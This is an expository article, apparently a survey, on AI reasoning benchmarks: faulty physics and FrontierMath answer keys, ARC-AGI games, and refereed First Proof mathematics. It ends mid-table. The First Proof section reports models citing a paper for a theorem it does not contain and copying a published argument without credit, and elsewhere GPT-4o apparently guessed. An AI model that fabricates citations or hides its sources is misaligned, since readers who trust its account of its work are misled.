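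Lawsen's objection does not explain this collapse, because the reasoning models rarely reached their output limit and tended to write less as the problems got harder.

The team also turned the networks into logic problems, in which a road from A to B became a rule such as "if someone is a cat, then they are a mammal". The models had to give only the next step of the proof. R1 and o3 began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64. Their accuracy settled near one half when there were two possible steps and near one quarter when there were four, as it would if they were guessing. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy, and its answers averaged fewer than ten tokens. Rameshkumar and colleagues suspect that it guessed more often than the others.

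Much of the models' difficulty with these problems seems to lie in finding one entry in a long, shuffled list, though the researchers conclude that the models' reasoning breaks down. When they examined R1's working in 20 cases where it wrongly reported that no route existed, they found that in 15 it had overlooked a road that it needed and that the problem had listed. Models also failed on long networks with no choices, where they only had to follow one road after another. When the researchers listed those roads in the order of travel, every model was nearly perfect. Finding an entry in a list matters for reasoning too, since a long proof may depend on a fact from many pages earlier, but it is not what most people mean by the word.

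In most of the real networks that the team examined, such as collections of linked facts, a lookahead of 100 occurred less than 1% of the time. The problem may matter more for proofs. In a collection of real mathematical proofs, half had about 16 lines or more and a quarter had about 32 or more, and accuracy on the logic problems collapsed at lookaheads in that range. The comparison is loose because a line of a proof is not the same as a step of lookahead.

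Rameshkumar and colleagues also thought that models unable to handle more complex reasoning would be unlikely to succeed at automated research. By September 2026, models had helped to settle long-standing conjectures in mathematics, according to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Newer models may search better. Following hundreds of roads in a shuffled list may also never have been a good guide to research ability, and may be even less of one now that a model can write a short program to do it.

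### Instructions that go against familiar patterns

Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021. In its strong form, the claim is that models only reproduce surface patterns, such as which words tend to follow which. Ordinary questions are a poor test of this claim because the right answer is usually also the most familiar one. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) instead gave models descriptions of invented languages in which correct output looks nothing like normal text, with no examples to copy.

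In one experiment, Zimmerman and colleagues asked models for an ordinary English story but included in the prompt a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. In another version, they described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. They ran each version 50 times per model. A model that merely echoed its prompt would use the pairs about equally often in both versions. But the listed pairs made up 57% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's median story in the new language, compared with 0.2% in its median ordinary story. Llama, the only model not trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between the two versions.

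Other tasks required models to add an extra verb beside each normal one, or to translate into an invented system. In the hardest translation, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt, but some models still produced it exactly. To check for contamination, the team searched eight collections of training text for 19 distinctive strings from the tasks. They found only one of the strings, and it appeared in unrelated contexts.

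This is good evidence against the strong claim, at least for the better models, but as Zimmerman and colleagues say, it isn't evidence of reasoning. They set out to show that models can sometimes act on what an instruction means, and they accept that even this is pattern matching if patterns can be abstract enough. So anyone who says a model is "only" matching patterns needs to say which patterns. Familiar text still had some influence, since just seeing the list made every model use the rare pairs a little more often in its English stories.

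### Physics answers that graders wrongly rejected

Low scores need checking as well. In 2026 leading models still scored badly on several physics benchmarks, although some physicists who used them at work found them very capable. To find out why, Ansari and colleagues, led from Yale University, had physicists judge whether the model had made a mistake, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the question or its official answer was faulty.

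On four of the six benchmarks, the reviewers looked only at questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol appeared to have failed. It had up to five attempts at each question on two of the tests and one attempt on the others. The original graders rejected its answers to 250 of the 502 questions, and the reviewers blamed the model for 12 of those:

| Benchmark | Rejected | Faulty question or official answer | Correct answer rejected | Model's mistake |
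|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics (expert questions) | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench (school to Olympiad level) | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics (advanced problems) | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics (undergraduate) | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Some of the faults are easy to see. A PHYBench problem asks for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth, each of weight P. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the official answer is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second, but the grading program gave no credit because the expressions look different.

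The official answer to one HLE-Physics question is −√2. That value is impossible because the correct answer, which is 2 − √2, is a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, and neither can be negative.

One question in PRISM-Physics asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector and offers three times to choose from, but gives no speed or distance. GPT-5.6-Sol answered that the time can't be determined from the information given. It lost the point, though a guess of 33 nanoseconds would have been marked correct.

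Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 cases and disagreed on 56, which a third person settled. In 34 of those, they disagreed over whether the question or the grader was at fault, so only the other 22 concerned whether the model was wrong. More seriously, the reviewers saw an AI-generated preliminary review of each case, which may have influenced them.

The corrected scores need more careful interpretation than the error counts. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's average over four attempts rose from 47% to 79% after the team removed 86 questions that the model had failed in the audit. Removing failed questions raises a score whether or not the questions were faulty. The original 47% of 202 questions is about 95 correct answers, which would be 82% of the remaining 116. The increase is therefore only as reliable as the judgement that those 86 questions were faulty. Ansari and colleagues reply that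 the model had often solved a removed question correctly but lost the point because the official answer was wrong. However, nobody checked the questions the model had passed, and some of those may also have been faulty.

CMT-Benchmark, which has 50 problems about the theory of solids and other condensed matter, gives cleaner evidence. Experts checked every question, regardless of the model's answers. They corrected 29 and removed one. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 61% to 87%, with the same grader used before and after the changes.

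Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) collected the 71 research-level challenges in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* from more than 50 physicists. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged around 32% over five attempts at 70 challenges, and 87.5% after corrections to the benchmark. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports a rise from around 32% to 94.4%, but those two figures measure different things, because 94.4% is the share of 54 challenges that the model solved at least once in four attempts.

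Faulty wording explains little of that rise. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 83% on the original wording of the 56 challenges that the experts reviewed. The official answers are private, so this score relies on answers the experts worked out themselves. Ansari and colleagues suspect that the original grading rejects correct answers, as PHYBench's did, but they could not see its decisions on individual answers. Some of the experts' answers may also be wrong, since only one expert reviewed each challenge. A large mistake is less likely because, in a separate check, Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and its model Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4%.

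After the corrections to all six tests, GPT-5.6-Sol still got 45 questions wrong in at least three out of four attempts. Some of its mistakes had little to do with physics. On one question it correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128, but in all four attempts it added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. On another, it was told to leave out a certain wavelength of light but used it every time. In other cases it got the physics wrong. For example, it applied a rule about the centre of mass to the landing places of an exploding projectile's fragments, although the fragments might land at different times.

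All these problems have definite answers, but much of physics does not consist of such problems. John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, told The News International that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. He thinks interesting physics begins when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it. The team set AI agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them.

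### The corrections to FrontierMath

Even in mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether an answer is right, benchmarks can contain faulty problems. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of hundreds of original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. Earlier human reviews had found that about one problem in 20 needed correcting, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

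In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Errors were only slightly less common in the hardest tier, where Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems (38%), compared with 128 of the other 300 (43%).

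The errors also affect conclusions drawn from the old version. Epoch AI's *AI in math* records that in October 2025, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI judged that less than 70% were within their reach. Some of the problems that seemed out of reach may have had wrong official answers, in which case a correct answer would have been marked wrong.

As models improve, they become more useful for finding errors in a benchmark's official answers. If several strong models independently reach the same answer and it differs from the official one, the official answer is worth rechecking. This method misses mistakes that the models also make, because their answers then match the official one.

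### Errors in both directions

Faults in a test matter less if they lower every model's score by the same amount, as they nearly did on FrontierMath. Digital Applied reports that correcting the faults raised all the models' scores and left their rankings mostly unchanged.

On PHYBench, by contrast, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro originally led GPT-5.6-Sol by 46.5% to 26.5%. After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol had 90.2% and Gemini 89.9%, so the 20-point lead had vanished. (The team had removed 13 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed, but that could account for only about 4 points of its gain. Nearly all the rest came from better grading.)

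Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that flawed benchmarks may promote underperforming models as well as penalise better ones. A weaker model can score well by guessing, as GPT-4o apparently did on the logic problems, or because the test is contaminated or its questions look hard but need almost no search. Since the errors run in both directions, readers can't correct for them by assuming that all scores are a little too high or too low, and someone has to check the questions and answers themselves.

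Flawed questions can also harm the models themselves if developers train them on similar material. A model trained with reinforcement learning on the electron question would learn to pick 33 nanoseconds and would lose credit for pointing out that the question had no answer.

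## Exams with known answers

Nearly all the benchmarks in these audits are known-answer tests, meaning the people who set the questions already have the correct answers. These tests are easy to grade, but they don't stay difficult for long. Since 2021, researchers have published a series of exams that the leading models initially did poorly on, and most are now saturated.

### From school problems to research mathematics

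Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published GSM8K in 2021 to test whether language models could carry out several simple steps in a row. Its problems take two to eight steps of arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. The best system at the time solved about 55%. MATH, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the same year, takes its problems from high-school competitions, where the hard part is finding a method. No model at the time scored above 7%. A doctoral student who didn't much like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%.

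David Rein and colleagues designed GPQA in 2023 so that specialists could answer the questions but others couldn't easily look up the answers. Biologists, physicists and chemists wrote multiple-choice questions in their own fields. Other specialists in the same field scored 65%, while skilled people from different fields scored 34%, even with web access and typically more than half an hour per question. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-4 scored 39%.

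Humanity's Last Exam followed in 2025, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It has about 2,500 questions from specialists in dozens of subjects, including one about the tendons attached to a small bone in hummingbirds. The leading models scored under 10% at launch, partly because the makers had tried out each question on several models and removed the questions that the models could answer. A low first score on such a test is therefore weaker evidence about the models' ability than it appears.

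The answers to FrontierMath's problems are almost impossible to guess because they are often very large whole numbers or complicated exact expressions. The model submits a short program that returns its answer. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes the four levels of difficulty. Tier 1 is about as hard as a difficult undergraduate or Olympiad problem, Tier 2 suits an advanced graduate student, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory questions that doctoral students meet early on. For Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in July 2025, professors and postdoctoral researchers mostly spent several weeks on a small piece of research, then condensed the result into a question that a program could grade.

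When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, no leading model scored as high as 2%. By the time its Tier 4 appeared, models had together solved only three of that tier's 50 problems, and only by relying on correct assumptions they had not properly justified. Epoch AI suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, 14 months after Tier 4 launched, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, which would correspond to solving 40 of the 41 private problems.

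Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. The grading could not have revealed this difference, because it checks only the answer.

OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and can see part of it, which might give its models an advantage. The figures in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from autumn 2025, allow a rough check. OpenAI then had access to 28 of the 48 private problems. Its GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of two runs, and five of those were among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. So the model solved 25% of the unseen problems and 11% of the others. This small sample shows no sign that access helped.

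The table also includes the ARC-AGI puzzles and games, which have a different aim:

| Test | Typical item | How people did | Best early score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (2021) | School word problem | No formal baseline | About 55% | Saturated by 2024 |
| MATH (2021) | High-school competition problem | 40% (doctoral student), 90% (Olympiad medallist) | 6.9% | Saturated by 2024 |
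| GPQA (2023) | Graduate-level multiple-choice science question | 65% (specialists) | 39% | Saturated by May 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | Specialist question in any academic subject | No baseline at launch | Under 10% | 47% on the physics questions, before corrections (GPT-5.6-Sol) |
| FrontierMath (Tiers 1–3 in 2024, Tier 4 in 2025) | Original problem with an exact answer | No overall score; takes experts hours to weeks | Under 2% (Tiers 1–3), about 5% (Tier 4) | 97.6% on Tier 4 (GPT-6 Astra) |
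| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Coloured grids that follow a hidden rule | At least two people solved each puzzle | 24% (2025 competition) | 91.25% (2026 competition) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Small game without instructions | People can solve every game | 0.51% | 81.2% with the standard scaffold, 100% with a company's own settings |

### The 2025 Olympiad

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for some of the world's best high-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* treats this as the tipping point for AI in mathematics.

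Contestants at the Olympiad write full proofs, and examiners give each one up to seven points, so a correct final answer loses marks if the argument has a gap. Five complete solutions earn 35 points out of 42, which was enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so no model could have memorised the solutions.

Official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria that they used for the students. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) points out how unusual this was for an AI test, although it went so smoothly that few people remarked on it. The judges had decades of practice in grading such proofs, and AI researchers could simply make use of it. (This applies to Google DeepMind's entry. OpenAI announced the same score but had three former medallists grade its model's proofs.)

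Quanta Magazine adds that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so success on them didn't necessarily mean that AI would be useful in research. The result mattered partly because some mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone then began trying them on their own work, and found that the models could help with new results as well as puzzles.

### Why the classic recipe stopped working

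According to Epoch AI, most reasoning benchmarks had followed the same recipe. The questions used only text, the answers were easy to grade, an expert could finish a task within several hours, and experts did better than AI. By May 2026, Epoch AI considered that combination obsolete because it had become hard to find short written questions with checkable answers that experts could answer and models couldn't.

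This is roughly what one would expect, because developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The features that made these exams cheap to run also made it easy to train models on similar material.

Epoch AI's solution is to keep most of the recipe but drop at least one part. The easiest part to drop may be the restriction to text. Its staff bought a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled the parts, and gave AI systems a picture of them and the instruction manual. For each part, the system had to name the step that first used it. The best models scored around 40%. Epoch AI had no proper human baseline, but informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. The answers are still easy to grade, and reading diagrams is clearly a useful skill. One person can make a test like this in about a week.

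Another option is to make the tasks longer. Early tests of this kind filled a model's context window, the text it can take in at once, with data to keep track of. These tests may soon be too easy as well. Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80% on one called GraphWalks, where earlier models had scored under 40%. Epoch AI had more hope for games that a model plays many times, since people get good at games by playing them repeatedly. In May it thought models probably could not improve this way, though the evidence was patchy.

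In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports on a test in which models play the board game *Earthborne Rangers* ten times. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially with practice.

Researchers can also give up easy grading and have people judge the work. Epoch AI suggests using contests and journals that already do this, for example by seeing whether an AI system can win a short-story competition or publish a law review article. The remaining option is to set tasks that no expert has managed, such as open mathematical problems that have no answer key but whose solutions a program can easily check.

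Some of the four options will last longer than others. Models happened to lag on images and longer tasks in 2026, and the rapid progress on board games suggests that this lag may be short. Open problems are harder to exhaust because nobody knows how difficult the hardest ones are.

Trick questions seem less likely to remain useful as tests. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed one GSM8K question, and that some models advised walking to a nearby car wash to get the car cleaned. Such mistakes help rebut claims that AI never errs. But people also get the GSM8K question wrong, and in a real task a model would have more chances to notice the problem, for instance when it arrived at the car wash without the car.

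### Puzzles that are new to the machine

The exams from GSM8K to FrontierMath became harder by requiring more expertise. Tasks in the ARC-AGI series, which the researcher François Chollet began in 2019, are meant to require no expertise, to be easy for people, and to be unlike anything the machine has seen. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling in each closed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

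The tests are designed this way because ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). By this definition, a high score in organic chemistry is weak evidence of intelligence, because the system may have needed far more chemistry material to learn from than any student does.

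The puzzles stayed hard for AI systems longer than most exams did, but scores eventually rose. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, gives 24% as the best score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the 2025 competition. Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Competition entries have to run offline, so they lag behind the best commercial systems. When the third version of the puzzles came out in March 2026, The Decoder described the first two as already effectively saturated, largely because of better scaffolds.

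In 2026, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That was one of the year's lower scores, but leading language models are thousands of times larger. If a model that small can solve about a third of the puzzles, a system may not need much general ability to do well on them, and the test may share some of the weakness of chess.

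ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. At each turn the system gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal actions, but it isn't told the rules or how to win. A player might press a key, see a square move, run it into a wall, and later find that touching one shape makes another disappear. The player has to guess the rules and the goal from such observations, which makes the task closer to abduction than most exams are. ARC Prize says the games test exploring, modelling how the game works, setting goals, and planning. Some of the games are private, so developers can't train on them.

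The score depends on efficiency as well as success. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. A system gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as those people. A low score can therefore mean that the system failed or that it succeeded after many unnecessary actions.

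The best score ARC Prize had verified was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with a different one. It took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize found that Astra turned what it saw into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of the game. With the standard scaffold, a full run cost less at maximum effort (about $26,000) than at medium effort (about $48,000), because Astra needed fewer moves.

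The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what the model retains between moves. With the standard scaffold, it carries forward only the notes it saves. The other scaffold also preserves its earlier reasoning, and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of these two changes on GPT-5.6-Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard scaffold, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's.

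The scaffold that preserves a model's reasoning seems better for comparing a model with a person, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard scaffold is better for comparing models from different companies, since they all get the same set-up. By December, according to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard scaffold with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the scaffold that preserves its reasoning.

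It is hard to say how much of the progress since March came from better models. Zeng and colleagues built a scaffold that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. They report about 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6-Sol, which had scored 13.33% on the same games without the scaffold. But these games were public, so anyone could study them while designing a scaffold. Zeng and colleagues also reran games with low scores, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. Their scores are good evidence that the scaffold matters a lot, but weaker evidence of how the models would do on a game that was new to both the models and the scaffold's designers.

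In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using an open-source model on a single graphics card. The system keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. Frieder attributes the result to many such design and training choices rather than to any one of them.

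### Comparing models and tracing failures

Exams remain the easiest way to compare models, because every model can answer the same questions under the same conditions. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, which can still separate models after some of the individual tests have saturated. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167. Someone choosing a model for programming would learn more from the separate scores than from the overall ranking.

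Researchers can also repeat a fixed set of questions many times, which helps distinguish the problems a model can solve from those it solves reliably. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports the results of running GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems on a single run and 46% at least once in the 32 runs. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, from 5.4 percentage points when going from one run to two, down to 1.5 points when going from 16 to 32. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten problems it had never solved, and it solved none of them.

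If a later model scores 46% on one run, it may be solving the same problems as GPT-5 more reliably, or it may be solving some that GPT-5 never could. Readers can tell which from a list of the problems solved, but not from the score alone.

Exams can also help to explain why a system fails at a longer job. If a robot puts a bookcase together badly, it may have misread the manual, planned the steps in the wrong order or dropped a screw. A test like Epoch AI's furniture quiz checks separately whether it can read the manual correctly. ARC-AGI-3 records every move, so researchers can also look for the kinds of error a system makes, which are more useful to a developer than its score. ARC Prize examined 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, and found three recurring kinds of error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic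 reasoning errors*.

### What the answer key gives away

An exam with known answers cannot show that a system can work on problems whose answers nobody knows. This is partly because the existence of an answer key is a clue. The solver can infer from it that the problem has a solution, that somebody found it with existing methods, and that it probably has a tidy form. A student who gets a messy expression halfway through an exam question can reasonably suspect a mistake and go back, even though a researcher who gets one may be on the right track. Someone has also already chosen the question and worded it to have one correct answer, which in research can be much of the work.

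The same model can do very differently on problems with known answers and on open problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved 3% of them, but almost all of Tier 4. The lack of known answers can't explain the whole difference, because Bloom had picked the problems partly for their difficulty and Astra had to write formal proofs on a budget of $300 per problem. Still, nobody could have predicted from a Tier 4 score near 100% whether Astra would solve 3% or 50% of the open problems.

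A model that scores well on exams may also be able to do other work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports, alongside the Tier 4 score, that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. ARC Prize is planning a fourth version of its test for early 2027, aimed at tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

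## Open-ended tasks judged by experts or by measured results

A test doesn't need an answer key if specialists read the answers, or if the task produces something a computer can measure, such as the speed of a program. Then an answer that nobody anticipated can still get full marks. But expert reading is slow and expensive, and a measurement only helps if it is close to what people care about.

### First Proof

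First Proof is a series of tests in which AI systems write complete proofs and mathematicians check them. Leading models are very good at searching the literature and recognising an old result in new wording, so a correct answer to a published problem may only show that a model can search. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) therefore collected ten questions from their own research that they had answered but never published.

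The contributors' proofs help the graders, but they don't work as an answer key, because a system may find a different proof that is just as good. As on an exam, though, every problem is known to have a manageable solution. The proofs in the first batch were about five pages or less, and most of the questions were lemmas, small results used to prove larger ones.

The organisers released the first batch in February 2026 and let anyone try it for about a week. In their own trials, AI systems wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. An archived copy of a contributor's website contained a sketch of the proof for another problem, but the models still couldn't fill in the gaps.

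OpenAI did better with an unreleased model. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that OpenAI first thought six of the model's proofs were probably right, then withdrew one and settled on at least five. But OpenAI staff had sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts, so it was hard to say how much credit the model deserved. The organisers had set no rules for grading and described the first batch as an experiment.

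In mid-2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran the tests for the second batch themselves, giving four systems ten new problems, 24 hours and no human help (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were scaffolds that university teams built around commercial models. Errors on OpenAI's side left one system without an answer to the sixth problem, so there were 39 submissions.

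Thirty specialists, three for each problem, refereed the submissions much as they would for a journal. Two or three of them read each proof, which carried an animal name to hide which system had written it. The editors then rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass. Revisions to fix a gap were minor if the referees would trust a specialist to repair it without seeing the repair.

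Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this isn't a score of 70% for any one system. Counting the published decisions gives these results:

| System | Main underlying model | Passing proofs | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 submitted | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
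| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | The same | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil cost about 27 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed one more problem. The organisers think ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved the problem it missed because of the technical fault. The Princeton team also reported faults that corrupted parts of its run. Some verdicts were close, and Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, credits ProofCouncil with six or seven problems and ChatGPT with four or five.

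These scores are hard to compare with those on other tests. The contributors tried the problems on several models, with a 30-minute limit, before choosing the final ten, and the models solved none of those ten. So the set excluded problems that were easy for those models in April 2026, as well as any that needed a proof longer than eight pages.

The organisers fixed the problems in advance and reported every failure, so readers at least know how many problems there were in total. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao has complained that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures.

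### What the referees judged

Correctness counted most, but the referees also assessed whether a proof had new ideas, was well written, and credited earlier work. A correct and comprehensible proof received at least "minor revisions", even if it did poorly on the other criteria.

This rule mattered for the second problem, a variant of a question about the shortest paper strip that can form a Möbius band. Richard Schwartz had solved the original in a published paper. Three systems passed by adapting his argument, and some copied his terminology and even his labels. Two of the three never cited his paper. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human author would have been flagged for plagiarism. The referees found missing or faulty citations in at least 11 of the 17 passing proofs across the whole batch.

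In contrast, on the fifth problem, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ProofCouncil found a different approach from the contributors' own and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. On an exam that only required saying whether the statement was true, a lucky guess would have earned the same mark as this proof.

Expert judgement also helps when nobody has a complete answer. The third problem concerns a set of coins whose weights add up to 1, each of which lands heads with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the coins that land heads, whatever their weights, have at least a p chance of weighing p or more in total. The contributors had shown that this holds for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a famous conjecture. The referees passed ProofCouncil's answer, which missed that connection but proved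 the claim for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of fractions that appears to be new.

Many of the failed proofs covered routine steps in great detail but the hard one only briefly, by appeal to "standard arguments". On the fourth problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contained no such theorem. Someone who skimmed the proof might easily have believed it, which is one reason the organisers needed specialists.

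### The third batch and the cost of repeating the test

In October, the organisers tested five systems on ten more problems, this time with human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without a scaffold, solved seven. ProofCouncil had by then switched to Astra as its main model, with help from several others (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). A system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, solved none. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

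The scoring rules had changed as well. A wrong proof could now receive a negative score, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result got zero for correctness. This seems sensible, because a false proof wastes the reader's time. But because the two batches differ in both their problems and their scoring rules, *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling them. The rise from six to nine is good evidence that ProofCouncil improved, though it is a poor measure of how much.

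Running the models is cheap, but preparing the questions and grading the answers takes a lot of expert work. In the third batch, Astra's ten answers cost $36. The organisers had to find ten unpublished results, have a specialist check each human proof, and bring together about thirty referees for two days. A typical mathematician might think of only a few suitable questions a year. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading an AI's proof is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

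The organisers publish the problems and solutions afterwards, so each batch gives only one clean test. When the developers of a system called Ansatz later ran it on the second batch, they had to turn off web search (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the referees' reports from old batches to test whether AI can find the errors in a proof. If AI could do this reliably, later rounds would need much less of the referees' time.

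### Scores with no human ceiling

Some tasks don't need referees because the quality of an answer can be measured. *AlgoTune* (Press et al., 2025) gives a model a working program for a numerical task and asks for a faster one that is still correct. The speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one, so a program that takes 2 seconds instead of 6 has a speed-up of 3. No expert has to know the fastest possible program to score the result, and a model can keep improving after it has outperformed the people who wrote the original.

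AlgoTune combines its results with a harmonic mean, which limits the effect of one very large speed-up. If a model achieves speed-ups of 1, 1 and 100 on three tasks, the ordinary average is 34, but the harmonic mean is 3 / (1 + 1 + 0.01), or about 1.5. The best models of 2025 averaged around 1.7. Press and colleagues found that these models mostly tidied up the code or used faster libraries, and did not invent new algorithms.

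ALE-Bench, which Imajuku and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI published in 2025, uses 40 problems from programming contests run by AtCoder. A contestant might have to plan delivery routes, with shorter total distances scoring higher. Nobody knows the best possible routes, so even the winning solution may be improvable. Thousands of people have entered these contests, so the benchmark has an unusually good human baseline. Sakana AI's agent later came first among 804 entrants in a live contest in December 2025.

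*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to AI research. An AI agent has to do post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The agent gets a small raw model, one graphics processor, ten hours and a target test. It may search the web and choose its own data and methods, but it can't train on the test questions. Pairing each of four raw models with each of seven tests makes 28 jobs.

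The overall score is a weighted average of seven tests. Each test's weight is proportional to 1/g, where g is how much the official assistant version of a model improves on the raw version in that test, and the weights add up to 1. A test on which official training gains little therefore counts for more.

On the AIME mathematics exam, for example, the raw models average 1.7 and the official ones 29.2, so the gain is 27.5 and the raw weight is 1/27.5, or 0.0364. The seven raw weights add up to 0.1606, and 0.0364 / 0.1606 gives a final weight of 0.226. The same calculation for all seven tests, with the results of Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March 2026, looks like this:

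| Test | Raw models | Official models | Weight | Models trained by Claude | Points toward total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 29.2 | 0.226 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
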